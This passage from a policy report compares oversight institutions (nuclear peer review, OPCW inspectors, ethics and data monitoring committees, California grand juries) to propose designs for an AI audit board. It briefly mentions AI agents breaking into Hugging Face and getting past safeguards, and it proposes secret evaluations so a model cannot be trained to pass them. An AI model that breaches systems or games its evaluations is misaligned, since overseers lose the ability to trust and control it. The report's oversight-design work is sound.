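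The NRC had seen several warning signs:

- By the early 1990s both the NRC and the industry knew that boric acid could corrode a reactor's lid.
- GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that someone had shown to a resident inspector in 2000.
- The working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that inspectors knew of leaks but didn't pursue them, and that neither the residents nor their branch chief watched videos of the lid. NRC staff believed that dry boric acid wasn't corrosive.

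The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force blamed the NRC, the plant's owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on what had happened at other plants. INPO exists partly to make companies learn from each other's mistakes, so this criticism probably applies to it too.

INPO's evaluations from before 2002 were confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its teams missed the neglect or noticed it and failed to get it fixed. Better evaluators would help if the teams missed it, and stronger sanctions would help if they noticed it. After the discovery, INPO sent its members a confidential report, which someone leaked to the New York Times. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that INPO blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same.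 This frankness suggests that private reports can contain things a public one might soften.

The advisory committee was unlikely to notice the rust, because it works from documents and meetings and doesn't inspect plants. Still, the case shows a risk in the 2025 order. People in the industry had known of this kind of corrosion for about a decade, so a committee looking only for novel issues would have had little reason to ask about it.

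### Would peer review work for AI companies?

AI developers are less exposed to each other's accidents than nuclear utilities. People who fear reactors may not care which company owns the reactor that failed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and a worried customer could switch to a competitor. A developer might gain from another's accident if the accident wasn't bad enough to bring strict laws for all developers.

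Collective insurance could give the companies more of a shared interest in safety. If the six signatories of the White House Accord paid into one fund that covered serious accidents, each would lose money when another's carelessness caused one, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. The fund could receive the full reviews and use them to set each company's contribution, as the nuclear insurer does. The companies would have to agree on which accidents to cover, and a very large accident might exhaust the fund.

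Competition is a bigger obstacle. INPO developed among companies that mostly didn't compete for the same customers. Some utilities do compete today, and INPO says they still share safety information, so competition doesn't rule out peer review. But an engineer who studies how another plant maintains its pumps learns little that would help his employer win that plant's customers. An engineer from Google who spent three weeks with OpenAI's training team might learn which methods work, which don't, and when the next model is due. If every review team included two engineers from each of the other five signatories, the company under review would be hosting staff from all of its main American competitors in that group.

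INPO now faces a mild form of this problem. Several new companies are developing competing reactor designs, and Place told Gallier that they want to protect their intellectual property. INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them. Such an agreement may be enough when the companies talk to INPO's own staff, who don't design reactors. It offers much weaker protection against a visiting competitor, because he can't forget what he has seen when he returns to work.

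Staff loans pose the same problem for longer. INPO wants its borrowed engineers to take new ideas back to their employers after 18 to 24 months. An AI board would want to delay their return until the secrets they had learned were out of date. With a one-year cooling-off period, the lending company would lose its employee for up to three years and might offer only people it could easily spare.

Peer review also needs the backing of someone who can punish a company for refusing to improve. A utility that ignores INPO still has to deal with the NRC, which can take away its licence, and with an insurer that has read the report. The industry set up INPO partly to avoid stricter federal rules. The White House Accord has no equivalent of the NRC, so suspension from an AI institute would do a developer little harm unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

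An AI institute could still use peers for work that reveals less. For example, people who run secure test environments at one company could help write the questions for a review of another company's environments. The institute's permanent staff, with specialists from universities or security firms, would make the visit and see the answers. The peers would contribute what they know about what usually goes wrong without learning where a competitor's defences are weak.

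INPO's event-reporting system would be easier to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to visit a competitor. A developer whose agents got past a safeguard would tell the institute within six business days. Staff would remove the technical details that could help a competitor or an attacker, then warn the other companies and recommend what to check. With only six companies, the others might guess whose agents were responsible, but they could still check their own safeguards that week.

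## Chemical weapons inspectors: compulsory departure and protected secrets

An engineer on loan to INPO returns to her employer within about two years, bringing what she has learned. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs its inspectors directly, but they normally have to leave after a total of seven years. By then they may know a good deal about chemical plants and military sites in countries that don't trust each other.

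The OPCW checks whether countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Its inspectors visit military sites that hold or once held chemical weapons, and commercial plants, because some ingredients of these weapons are also used in ordinary products such as ink. Article VIII of the treaty, which acts.co.za reproduces, makes the inspectors part of a permanent secretariat under a director-general. Member countries appoint the director-general for four years and can renew the appointment once, so a director-general can serve up to eight years, a year longer than most of the secretariat's experts.

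### The seven-year limit

Member countries adopted the limit in July 1999. It applies to nearly all professional staff except those in language services, and it doesn't apply to support staff, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023), written by the ambassadors who led talks on changing the limit. So inspectors have to leave, but an assistant who manages their files can stay for decades.

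The OPCW (2003) set a target that, on average, one-seventh of the staff subject to the seven-year limit should leave each year. If everyone serves the full seven years, a seventh of them have served less than a year at any time, and the average time served is about three and a half years.

The OPCW's decisions barely explain the limit. They describe the OPCW as a "non-career organisation" and repeat the treaty's instruction to recruit highly competent staff from as many countries as possible. The limit helps the OPCW recruit from more countries, because each departure opens a post that someone from a different country could fill. It probably also reassures governments that no country's citizens can occupy the inspectorate for life. The main decisions don't mention the risk of inspectors becoming too friendly with the people they inspect, which was part of the reason the OCC rotated bank examiners.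 OPCW inspectors travel from site to site, so they have less chance to become friendly with the managers of any one plant.

### Twenty years of exceptions

The OPCW began making exceptions almost as soon as the limit started to matter.

| Decided | Who could stay or return | For how long | Maximum number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Staff who had reached seven years | To the end of 2009 | From January 2009, 10% of the staff who were under the limit in July 1999 |
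| 2014 | Former inspectors | Up to three years | 20% of inspectors |
| 2023 | Staff who had reached seven years | Up to three one-year extensions | 10 posts |
| 2025 | Former staff in posts the director-general selects | Another seven years, once only | 20 posts |

The 2003 exception was supposed to be temporary, but OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) extended it to April 2012 as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent". In 2011 the OPCW extended it again, to April 2016, in the same words.

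OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) allowed former inspectors to return after a full year away if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. Member countries declared that this set no precedent for most other staff, but in 2025 they extended rehiring to other staff. They have also renewed the rule for inspectors four times, and by 2022 it required a break of unspecified length instead of a full year. The next review was due at the annual conference of 23 to 27 November 2026.

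The exceptions didn't prevent a large loss of experience in 2023, which OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) had predicted. The pandemic had cut the number of inspections since 2020, so too few new inspectors had enough practice to be promoted, and 21 team leaders were about to reach the limit. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) reports that 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular term in 2023, including all 21 team leaders.

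The OPCW's earlier postponements may have helped to create the 2023 rush. The "one-time" exception ran out in April 2016, and anyone hired that year to replace the people it had protected would have reached the seven-year limit in 2023. Inspectors who joined in 2023 would reach the limit in 2030.

Newer inspectors also have less chance to learn about actual weapons. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, so inspectors who joined later couldn't spend months watching a destruction plant at work, as many earlier ones had. Inspectors still need this experience. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, OPCW inspectors and Syrian authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

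The OPCW has tried to get departing experts to pass on what they know. Since 2014 its member countries have asked for coaching and mentoring, and later for cross-training and contributions to technical databases. The OPCW's job advertisement *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* lists managing junior colleagues and helping with "knowledge management" as duties for returning inspectors, alongside leading inspections. This is a sensible use of people who return for at most three years. But twenty years after adopting the tenure limit, the OPCW (2019) still referred to efforts to build "a viable knowledge management system".

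### Is the limit worth it?

When the OPCW (2023) allowed extensions, it acknowledged that the limit might keep the secretariat from working as well as it could. In a recommendation six years earlier, its executive council had called rehiring a "critical requirement" for continuity in the inspectorate. These are serious admissions from an organisation that has kept the limit. But the assessments behind the rehiring decisions come from the secretariat, whose staff might want to stay longer, and the figures count departures without measuring whether inspections got worse.

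The clearest defence of compulsory departure came up in the 2023 talks. Most delegations supported modest changes, but some refused to let former staff return because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. This worry is reasonable, because former staff come disproportionately from countries that already had plenty of posts, and rehiring them leaves fewer vacancies for people from other countries. The OPCW (2025) accepted rehiring for up to 20 posts, normally after a break of at least three years, and will review the arrangement in 2027.

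Newcomers may also know current industrial methods better than someone who left a chemical company fifteen years ago. But compulsory departure means every inspector will need another job within a few years, perhaps at a company he has inspected. The KPMG case shows the harm this can do when the person leaving has valuable information. Compulsory departure also means more people learn secrets: if inspectors serve full terms and none are rehired, three people will hold the same post over 21 years.

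### Rules for handling secrets

Governments accept this turnover partly because strict rules cover what inspectors learn. The treaty has an annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW adopted its confidentiality policy in 1997, when inspections began.

The policy has three levels of confidential information, called Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The country that supplies the information chooses the level. According to guidance from the OPCW (2008), the choice depends on how much damage disclosure could do to a country, a company, a person or the OPCW, and how much of an advantage it could give someone else. A recipe for a cheaper dye might be harmless and still deserve a high level, because it would be valuable to a competitor.

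Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organisation may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Staff may share confidential information only with colleagues who need it for their work, and they must take as little as possible away from a site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the annex. Where they can, they keep records in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. Photographs and plans that matter only for inspecting one plant can be locked up there, so the next team can use them without the OPCW holding a copy.

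These duties continue after an inspector leaves. The annex forbids former staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, with no end date, and each employee also signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends. Because the organisation requires its experts to leave, these rules are at least as important as physical security.

### Inspecting an ink ingredient

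Managed access lets the inspected side control how inspectors see something sensitive, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. In challenge inspections, which one country can demand of another at short notice, the treaty's rules let the inspected side remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a room. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present, or ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

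A commercial plant can propose similar methods during a routine visit. Suppose a factory makes thiodiglycol, which goes into some inks but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Its government has declared that the factory made 60 tonnes last year. In the next hall, the company is developing a new dye and wants to keep the recipe secret. An inspection might go like this:

1. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. Government officials accompany the inspectors, because the treaty's obligations fall on the country.
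2. Managers brief the team about the site. They point out that the dye hall is sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, as the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows.
3. The inspectors examine the thiodiglycol equipment and compare records of production, stock and sales with the declared 60 tonnes.
4. They still need to know that none of the chemical goes next door to become mustard gas. The managers cover the control screens and let one inspector follow the pipes into the hall. They also provide a sample, which the team tests only for chemicals on the treaty's lists.
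5. The team goes through its preliminary findings with the officials and managers. Its final report is confidential, contains only facts relevant to the treaty, and has the government's comments attached.

The inspectors leave knowing that they found no listed chemical in the dye hall, but they haven't learned how to make the dye. If the records accounted for only 50 tonnes, the inspectors would have good reason to ask for more access. The government could still protect the recipe, but it would have to demonstrate compliance some other way.

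This works well when both sides want the inspection to succeed. It has been tested less against a country determined to hide something, because no government has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. The OPCW has investigated the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and elsewhere, but on an ad hoc basis (OPCW, 2025).

### When a secret gets out

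If a government alleges that a secret has leaked, the director-general must promptly investigate. She can discipline staff who broke the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW itself isn't liable for leaks by its staff, even if a company loses a valuable recipe.

The director-general has an interest in finding that her own staff did nothing wrong, so disputes over breaches that involve both a member country and the OPCW go to a separate Confidentiality Commission. The member countries appoint its 20 members at their annual conference, four from each of five regional groups, so no region can control it. A chemical company can't bring a case itself and has to persuade its government to do so. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general's opening statement, describes the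 rules as a way to reconcile intrusive inspections with governments' legitimate worries about sensitive information.

### What an AI audit body could copy

Managed access could improve on Anthropic's current arrangement with METR, under which the company decides when to share details of a model's architecture. Anthropic could still withhold most of the design, but it would have to show in some other way that the hidden part doesn't undermine its safety claim. For example, it could let one evaluator read the part that affects whether people can follow the model's reasoning, and redact the parts that only make the model cheaper to run.

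Deciding which parts are unrelated to safety is difficult because AI evaluators have no equivalent of the chemical inspectors' list of substances to look for. A technique that makes a model cheaper, for example, might also make its reasoning harder to read. Evaluators would need the right to return to a covered item if later evidence made it look relevant.

A developer could also run an agreed test on its own computers and give the evaluator only the result, much as a chemical test can report only whether a listed substance is present. A chemical weapons inspector can watch someone draw the sample from a pipe, but an evaluator would need a reliable way to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it planned to release.

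Keeping files locked at the developer's premises would work well with a secretariat's log of what each reviewer read, as long as the contract barred the developer from altering or destroying the files. A small commission, appointed jointly by the board and the developers, could rule on alleged leaks and perhaps on disputed redactions. Companies should be able to bring complaints to it themselves, which the OPCW's commission does not allow.

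A seven-year limit is harder to recommend. The geographical argument applies only to an international body, and an AI secretariat would struggle to replace a seventh of its experts every year. If a board wants a limit anyway, it should stagger the first appointments and decide at the start how many people can stay longer. This would avoid a year like 2023, when the OPCW lost 21 team leaders at once.

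None of these methods guarantees an inspector access. A government that refuses a required inspection breaks a treaty and has to answer to its 192 other members, whereas METR works at Anthropic only with the company's agreement. A national law could require domestic developers to admit inspectors, as national laws already require chemical plants to do. Governments would need a treaty to inspect developers in each other's countries.

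A treaty doesn't guarantee funding either. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, had used up an €8 million reserve, and planned to pause operational activities in December, The Straits Times reported. The United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October, according to a weapons expert the newspaper quoted. That contribution is about a fifth of the budget, roughly the most that Rosenbacke and colleagues would let one contributor supply to an AI board. Even with their cap, a board would need enough in reserve to get through a year in which its biggest contributor didn't pay.

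## Research ethics committees: what lay members add

Chemical weapons inspectors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are all specialists. The committees that approve research on human beings include lay members as well as specialists, and the lay members vote on studies they couldn't have designed. Although these committees have existed for decades, they provide fairly little evidence about what lay people contribute to technical decisions.

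A committee reviews a study before it starts. Suppose a company wants to test a new arthritis drug on 500 patients. The committee reads the research plan and the consent form, which tells patients what will happen to them and what could go wrong. It then decides whether the likely benefits justify the risks and whether patients will understand what they are agreeing to. If the committee refuses, the study can't go ahead.

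### Who counts as lay

American committees, called institutional review boards, usually belong to the hospital or university that does the research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members with varying backgrounds, including at least one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no affiliation with the institution, personally or through immediate family. The nonscientist and the outsider can be the same person, as *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* points out. So a hospital's committee could consist of four of its own researchers and one nonscientist from outside.

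The outsider doesn't have to be a lay person either. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) describes how Butcher joined the ethics board of Ochsner, an American health system, as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He had served on such boards for 25 years, and had once worked at Ochsner and submitted studies to its board. He was probably a very useful member, but he would have found it hard to see a study as a patient with no scientific training would.

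The United Kingdom used to guarantee lay members a larger share of seats on committees reviewing trials of medicines. *Additional Provisions Relating to Ethics Committees* (2015) set a maximum of 18 members and required at least a third to be lay. At least half of the lay members had to come from outside health care, clinical research and the management of health bodies. A full committee of 18 had at least six lay members, including at least three from outside those fields.

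New regulations replaced this on 28 April 2026. A committee now needs only five members, including a chair and one lay member, and those five can hold a valid meeting, according to *Research Ethics Committees that review clinical trials* by the Health Research Authority (HRA), which runs England's committees. The HRA says the change follows international standards and won't lower the quality of reviews, and it still intends to arrange meetings of at least seven members.

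The guaranteed lay share of the membership has fallen a lot, but the smallest valid meeting now needs one lay member in five, up from one strictly lay member in seven. The definition for that seat is also looser, so a hospital administrator, whom the old meeting rule excluded, now counts as lay. The Health Research Authority's *REC member roles and designations* also lists lawyers, academic ethicists, vets, and managers at drug companies who aren't involved in research. A similar definition for an AI audit board would let a developer's payroll manager take a lay seat, unless a separate conflict-of-interest rule excluded them.

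### 900 volunteers and a central office

England has 64 committees with about 900 members, according to the Health Research Authority's *Managing REC Members Recruitment and Appointment Policy* (2026). Members serve for up to five years and can renew once. After ten years they normally have to leave that committee, but they can join another. The HRA can extend a second term if a committee needs someone's expertise or has just taken on many new members. This exception is sensible because it lets the HRA keep experienced members where they are needed without dropping the limit for everyone.

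The ten-year limit applies to each committee separately, so a member's total service can be much longer. Gareth Tudor-Williams, who chairs a London committee, has been a member of the service for 28 years, according to an interview published by the Health Research Authority. But about 20% of members leave each year, which implies an average stay of around five years if the total number of members remains steady. Ordinary resignations probably remove far more experience than the limit does.

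Permanent staff make this turnover manageable. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) makes the HRA responsible for training members, writing standard procedures, accrediting committees across the UK and providing their information systems. Staff also check any further evidence a committee requests from an applicant. Current HRA employees can't become members, and former ones can join only in another UK nation, which prevents the people who run the service from also deciding its cases.

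The office also holds most of the files. The Health Research Authority's 2023 *Terms and conditions Research Ethics Committee REC membership* requires members to delete downloaded applications and forbids them to keep papers longer than they need to consider a study. An AI board could apply the same rules to its part-time members. Its secretariat would keep the archive, and members who left would remember some of what they had read but keep no documents.

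The Health Research Authority's *Increasing diversity of perspectives in our work* reports that only about 1% of members are under 30. One reason may be that members are unpaid and can't claim lost earnings as expenses. The same page reports that more than 800 members reviewed 3,126 new projects in a year and gave over 76,000 hours, or about 24 hours per project, shared among everyone who worked on it.

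Committees can work this quickly partly because they trust what applicants tell them. According to the policy document, they do not investigate whether the information is true. An AI audit board would exist largely to check whether developers' information is true, so its lay members would have a harder job.

### The case for lay members

*Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that, under World Health Organization guidance, lay members should represent the interests of possible participants and help a committee resist institutional bias. A researcher who has spent three years planning a trial wants it to happen, and colleagues on the committee may sympathise because they have trials of their own. A lay member, such as a retired bus driver, has no such interest and may be more like the patients who would bear the risk.

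Lay members can also ask about what experts take for granted. The Health Research Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies* gives examples, such as whether participants would understand what researchers want them to do. A specialist who has explained a procedure hundreds of times may no longer notice which part frightens people.

The public may also be more willing to accept decisions that professionals didn't make alone. Committee meetings are private. Outsiders can ask to observe, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement and cannot see the applications. Most people will never check a committee's work, so a lay member is there partly on their behalf. But one lay member among many experts could just make the committee look respectable. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* also reports more recent guidance from the World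 Health Organization, which warns against symbolic membership and recommends having enough lay members to influence decisions.

### What members say happens

Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies from around the world, 16 of them based only in the United States, in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*. They found that nonscientists and outsiders focus mostly on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest. Several studies described doctors and scientists dominating the discussion.

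The review's evidence consists of 19 surveys, 13 interview studies, five case studies based on surveys, interviews and documents, and one writing exercise. These methods can show whether lay members feel ignored, but they are poorly suited to showing whether lay members changed a decision. The results that Tumilty and colleagues summarise include no counts of how often lay members speak and no comparisons of decisions made with and without them.

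Lay members' experience also seems to vary with the committee. *Aligning clinical research ethics* describes such differences among American boards. The 28 nonscientists on 14 boards at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, said they contributed actively and other members listened to them. Studies at academic health centres found nonscientists and outsiders who felt badly prepared and not respected. So deference isn't inevitable, but these were separate studies that relied on people's own accounts, and they don't show what the government boards did differently. Even on those boards, a large majority of the nonscientists saw the consent documents as their main responsibility.

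*Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, based on an ethnographic study of British committees, describes the usual order of a meeting. Two members who have read the application closely lead a general discussion, and the chair gathers questions for the researcher, who then comes in to answer them. The committee then resumes its discussion and makes a decision. This gives a lay member at least two chances to raise a concern, but the chair can affect whether the researcher has to answer it.

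An AI board could make one of its two lead reviewers a lay member. She would then have to read the evidence closely and speak before the specialists had agreed among themselves. This might make her less likely to defer to them, but it would take more of her time.

The kind of evidence also affects how much lay members contribute. *Understanding the role of qualitative evidence synthesis in health and social care* drew on interviews with members and staff of British committees that write health guidelines. Several said that lay members participated more actively when the committee discussed research on patients' experiences. A doctor on one committee said that with very technical material, lay members "can't really chip in". The interviewees were relying on memory, and guideline committees do a different job, but the finding fits the research on ethics committees.

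### Whom do they represent?

Lay members have no constituency to consult. According to Tumilty and colleagues, nonscientists and outsiders often define themselves by what they are not, because nobody has given them a clear role. Such members surveyed in 1986 ranked representing participants fairly low among their priorities. In a British study, some members were unsure whether they were experts or lay people.

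One study in the review suggests a partial remedy. It compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a particular community. The nonscientists felt they lacked expertise, while the community members considered themselves experts on their community. People have less reason to defer when they are asked about something they know well. An AI board could therefore recruit the head of a hospital's emergency department as a lay member to consider how a cyberattack would affect patients, even though a medical committee would count the same person as an expert.

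Lay members also need time to learn, and many don't stay long enough. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees* surveyed 84 committee chairs and found that community representatives were especially hard to keep. It treats long service as an advantage because experienced members work faster. The HRA's 2023 terms required at least four hours of training a year, which is enough to learn the committee's procedures but probably not much statistics.

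More experience could bring lay members closer to the professionals' outlook. After eight years, a lay member who thinks of herself as part of the team may do careful work and get along with her colleagues, but she may have stopped asking the questions that made her useful. Hapeshi (2015) asked people to sort statements about the lay role and identified several distinct views, including that lay members are part of the committee's team and that they are skilled but not representative. These views don't establish whether anyone's judgement changed.

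It isn't known whether training or a lay chair would help. Many members in the review wanted more training, but Tumilty and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on which membership or training makes a committee most effective. Under the UK policy, candidates for chair should have led reviews and worked on subcommittees, but the policy doesn't specify a profession. A lay chair could make sure that the researcher answered a simple question before the discussion moved to dosage, but might also depend more on the experts to identify which technical disputes mattered.

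### Consent forms and scientific risk

Lay members rightly concentrate on consent forms, since they can judge better than the scientists on the committee whether patients will understand them. If an intelligent adult with no medical training can't understand a form, many patients won't either.

Lay members need experts to judge scientific risk. Suppose the arthritis drug might damage the liver, and the company plans to test patients' blood every four weeks. A lay member can notice that the form mentions "elevated transaminases" without explaining that this can be a sign of liver damage. She can also ask who will phone a patient whose result arrives on a Friday evening. But she needs a liver specialist to judge whether damage could become serious between tests, and she is unlikely to notice if the specialist is wrong.

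Even a committee's expert members may lack the knowledge to assess some research. Tumilty and colleagues found that only a minority of studies reported a general shortage of scientific expertise, but gaps appeared in areas such as data science and cutting-edge technologies. Outside experts helped when committees used them. In the UK these experts, called referees, answer the committee's questions but take no part in the decision, and the minutes record their advice.

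Referees would suit an AI board well. Lay members could have a biological test explained to them by an independent referee instead of the developer's staff, and later members could see from the written record what the board had relied on. The board would need to choose the referee carefully, since lay members would be unlikely to be able to correct a biased one.

### Results that the sponsor can't see

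Once a trial is running, some of the most sensitive decisions go to a data monitoring committee, whose members are different from those of the ethics committee. This small panel of experts reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The trial's sponsor, often a drug company, convenes the panel (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*). US regulations require one for only one kind of study (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024), but sponsors use them increasingly often.

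In many trials neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The data monitoring committee can see the results for each group separately, independently of the trial team, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) explains. In the usual arrangement, this works roughly as follows:

1. The trial sites send in their data without knowing which treatment each patient received.
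2. An independent statistician, who holds the list of treatments, compares the groups and prepares a confidential report.
3. The committee discusses the report in a closed session, without the sponsor.
4. The sponsor receives the recommendation but not the comparison behind it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long worried about sponsors seeing these comparisons, and an early draft of its *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* has a section on the risks. A company that knew its drug was slightly ahead might be tempted to end the trial early or change what the trial measured. If doctors heard that the drug was behind, they might stop enrolling patients before anyone knew whether the difference was real.

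Judging whether a drug is causing extra deaths in a trial takes expertise. Suppose an arthritis trial has 250 patients in each group, and 12 have died on the drug compared with 5 on the placebo. If the drug made no difference, each of the 17 deaths would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and chance alone would put 12 or more in the drug group about 7% of the time. The committee has to weigh this against the causes of the deaths and what doctors already know about the drug. If it looks at the results every few months, it also has to allow for the greater risk of a false alarm. A lay member could follow the explanation, but would find it hard to say whether the trial should stop.

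Medicine therefore tends to use lay people to judge whether to ask patients to take a risk, and specialists to interpret confidential results. This division seems sensible for AI too, although the specialists' panel has its own problems, since the sponsor convenes it and its recommendations are only advisory. Experts and companies also disagree about what the panel should see. After the FDA proposed new guidance in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the medical device industry's trade group objected to withholding effectiveness results from the people reviewing certain safety problems. The drug industry's trade group thought that an independent statistician might be unnecessary in early trials, according to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance*.

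An AI board could give the statistician's job to an evaluator or to its own secretariat. For example, the evaluator might run 200 secret hacking tasks on a model at several points during its training. A panel of security specialists would see the scores and tell the developer to continue, add safeguards or pause. The developer wouldn't see the tasks, so it couldn't train the model to pass them the way KPMG prepared for its inspections.

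This would be harder to keep secret than a drug trial. The model would normally run on the developer's computers, which could record every task the evaluator gave it, so the two sides would need a sealed testing environment or a separate copy of the model. The arrangement would keep the board's tests secret from the developer, but the developer can also run its own hacking tests and may already have a good idea of what the model can do. The developer would also eventually need enough detail to fix whatever the panel had found.

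### What a lay member could judge on an AI board

Much of the evidence before an AI board would be technical, but each subject also raises questions that don't require a specialist.

| Subject | A lay member could judge | A specialist would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Whether an ordinary reader could tell from the report what nobody tested | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do |
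| Safeguards | Whether the company reported a repair by the date it promised | Whether the repair would stop a skilled attacker |
| Decisions | Whether the person who could stop a release saw the warning in time | Whether the warning was technically sound |
| Redactions | Whether the company's reason fits the categories it agreed to | Whether the passage would help an attacker or a competitor |

The questions in the middle column matter a good deal. Critics of OpenAI's assessor programme, for instance, objected mainly to restrictions on whom the assessors could talk to, and a lay member could understand this without knowing how to train a model.

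Expertise in estimating risk gives specialists no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. If they estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help someone cause a serious epidemic, a lay member is as entitled as they are to judge whether the model's benefits justify that risk. But she needs an estimate she can trust, and specialists in frontier AI may give her several that differ widely. She could at least insist that the board publish them all instead of an average.

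The best evidence of lay members' influence concerns consent forms, which have no close counterpart in AI. A patient can read about a trial and refuse to join, but nobody asks for the consent of people who might be harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack. The nearest equivalent is probably the public version of an audit report. A lay member could read it before publication and send it back if she couldn't tell what the auditors had been unable to check. She should also see the full report so that she can judge whether the public version leaves out anything important.

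A single lay member would struggle to do all this. The old British minimum of one-third lay members seems a better starting point for an AI board, with at least two at every meeting so that neither has to object alone. A lay majority, like the non-accountants' majority on the PCAOB, would give them more influence, but it would leave fewer seats for the scarce people who can judge the tests. Pay would also help, because a board that relied on volunteers would mostly attract people who could afford to work for nothing.

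## Citizens chosen for short terms: California's civil grand juries and East Belgium's citizens' council

California's civil grand juries and East Belgium's citizens' council reserve no seats for specialists, and their members leave much sooner than the lay members of a research ethics committee, who sit beside specialists and can stay for ten years. A grand jury investigates local government for one year and then dissolves. The Belgian council replaces a third of its members at a time and has a permanent secretary, so it can more easily find out what happened to earlier recommendations.

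### One year on a civil grand jury

Each of California's 58 counties must have a grand jury that looks into how local government works. A jury usually serves from 1 July to the following 30 June. Nevada is the only other state that gives grand juries such powers, according to *California's Civil Grand Juries and Prison Conditions 2007–2017* (Adeleye, Oakes and Killingley, 2020). Most juries have 19 members, but those in counties with at least four million people have 23, and those in the smallest counties can have 11.

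Citizens volunteer to serve on California's civil grand juries. A judge picks a panel of applicants with suitable skills from different parts of the county, and a lottery decides which of them serve. The lottery stops the judge from choosing the final jury, but it doesn't make the jury representative of the county, because few people with a job can spare the time. Orange County tells applicants to expect to work four or five days a week, and jurors tend to be older or retired.

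Jurors can read public records, question witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. This gives them more legal power to get information from a county jail than METR has to get it from Anthropic. But they can't order anyone to make changes. According to the California Grand Jurors' Association, they publish about 900 reports a year across the state and rely on newspapers and voters to put pressure on officials.

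Jurors swear to keep their proceedings secret for life, and nobody can subpoena the minutes of their meetings, according to the Monterey County Civil Grand Jury's *Continuity and Compliance Report*. The jury's reports can't name the people it interviewed, which makes it safer for a clerk to criticise her boss.

The state's Penal Code lets the judge keep up to ten willing jurors for a second year. On a jury of 19, that could preserve a lot of experience, but courts may not use this power much. The San Francisco Civil Grand Jury complained in *Improving Continuity Review for Increased Public Accountability* (2019) that there was a new set of volunteers every year.

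Officials have to answer the jury in writing. Elected officials and heads of agencies get 60 days, and governing bodies such as a city council get 90. They must agree or disagree with each finding and explain any disagreement. For each recommendation, the California Penal Code allows only four replies:

1. The official has carried it out, and summarises what happened.
2. The official will carry it out, and gives a timeframe.
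3. It needs further study, which the official describes and will finish within six months of the report's publication.
4. The official won't carry it out because it is unwarranted or unreasonable, and explains why.

An AI audit board could use the same four replies almost unchanged. A developer could still refuse a recommendation, but it could not respond with a polite acknowledgment and then do nothing.

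### Checking up on old promises

A jury usually publishes its reports at the end of its term, so it has dissolved by the time most replies arrive. Under section 933 of the Penal Code, the foreperson must stay available for 45 days after the term ends to explain the recommendations. But if the jury publishes on its last day, the first replies aren't due until 60 days later. Anyone who thinks a respondent misunderstood the report may no longer have a juror to ask.

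When the San Francisco jury of 2018–19 tried to find out what had happened to its predecessors' recommendations, it had to go through 24 years of reports by hand because nobody had indexed them. Earlier juries had published a follow-up report in only 14 of the previous 23 years, and none of the three juries between 2015 and 2018 had formed a committee to write one. The reports and replies were public, but each new group of volunteers had little time to prepare and would have had to spend much of it sorting through earlier juries' work.

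The jury then checked 606 replies to reports from 2014 to 2018. Most had arrived on time, but 72 (12%) had a problem. In 37 cases the official gave no date for acting or finishing a study, and in 35 the date had passed without an update. The jury also found three reports, including one on the city's crime lab, whose replies met the legal requirements but didn't address what the jury had meant. The law doesn't require officials to keep reporting until they have carried out a recommendation or rejected it.

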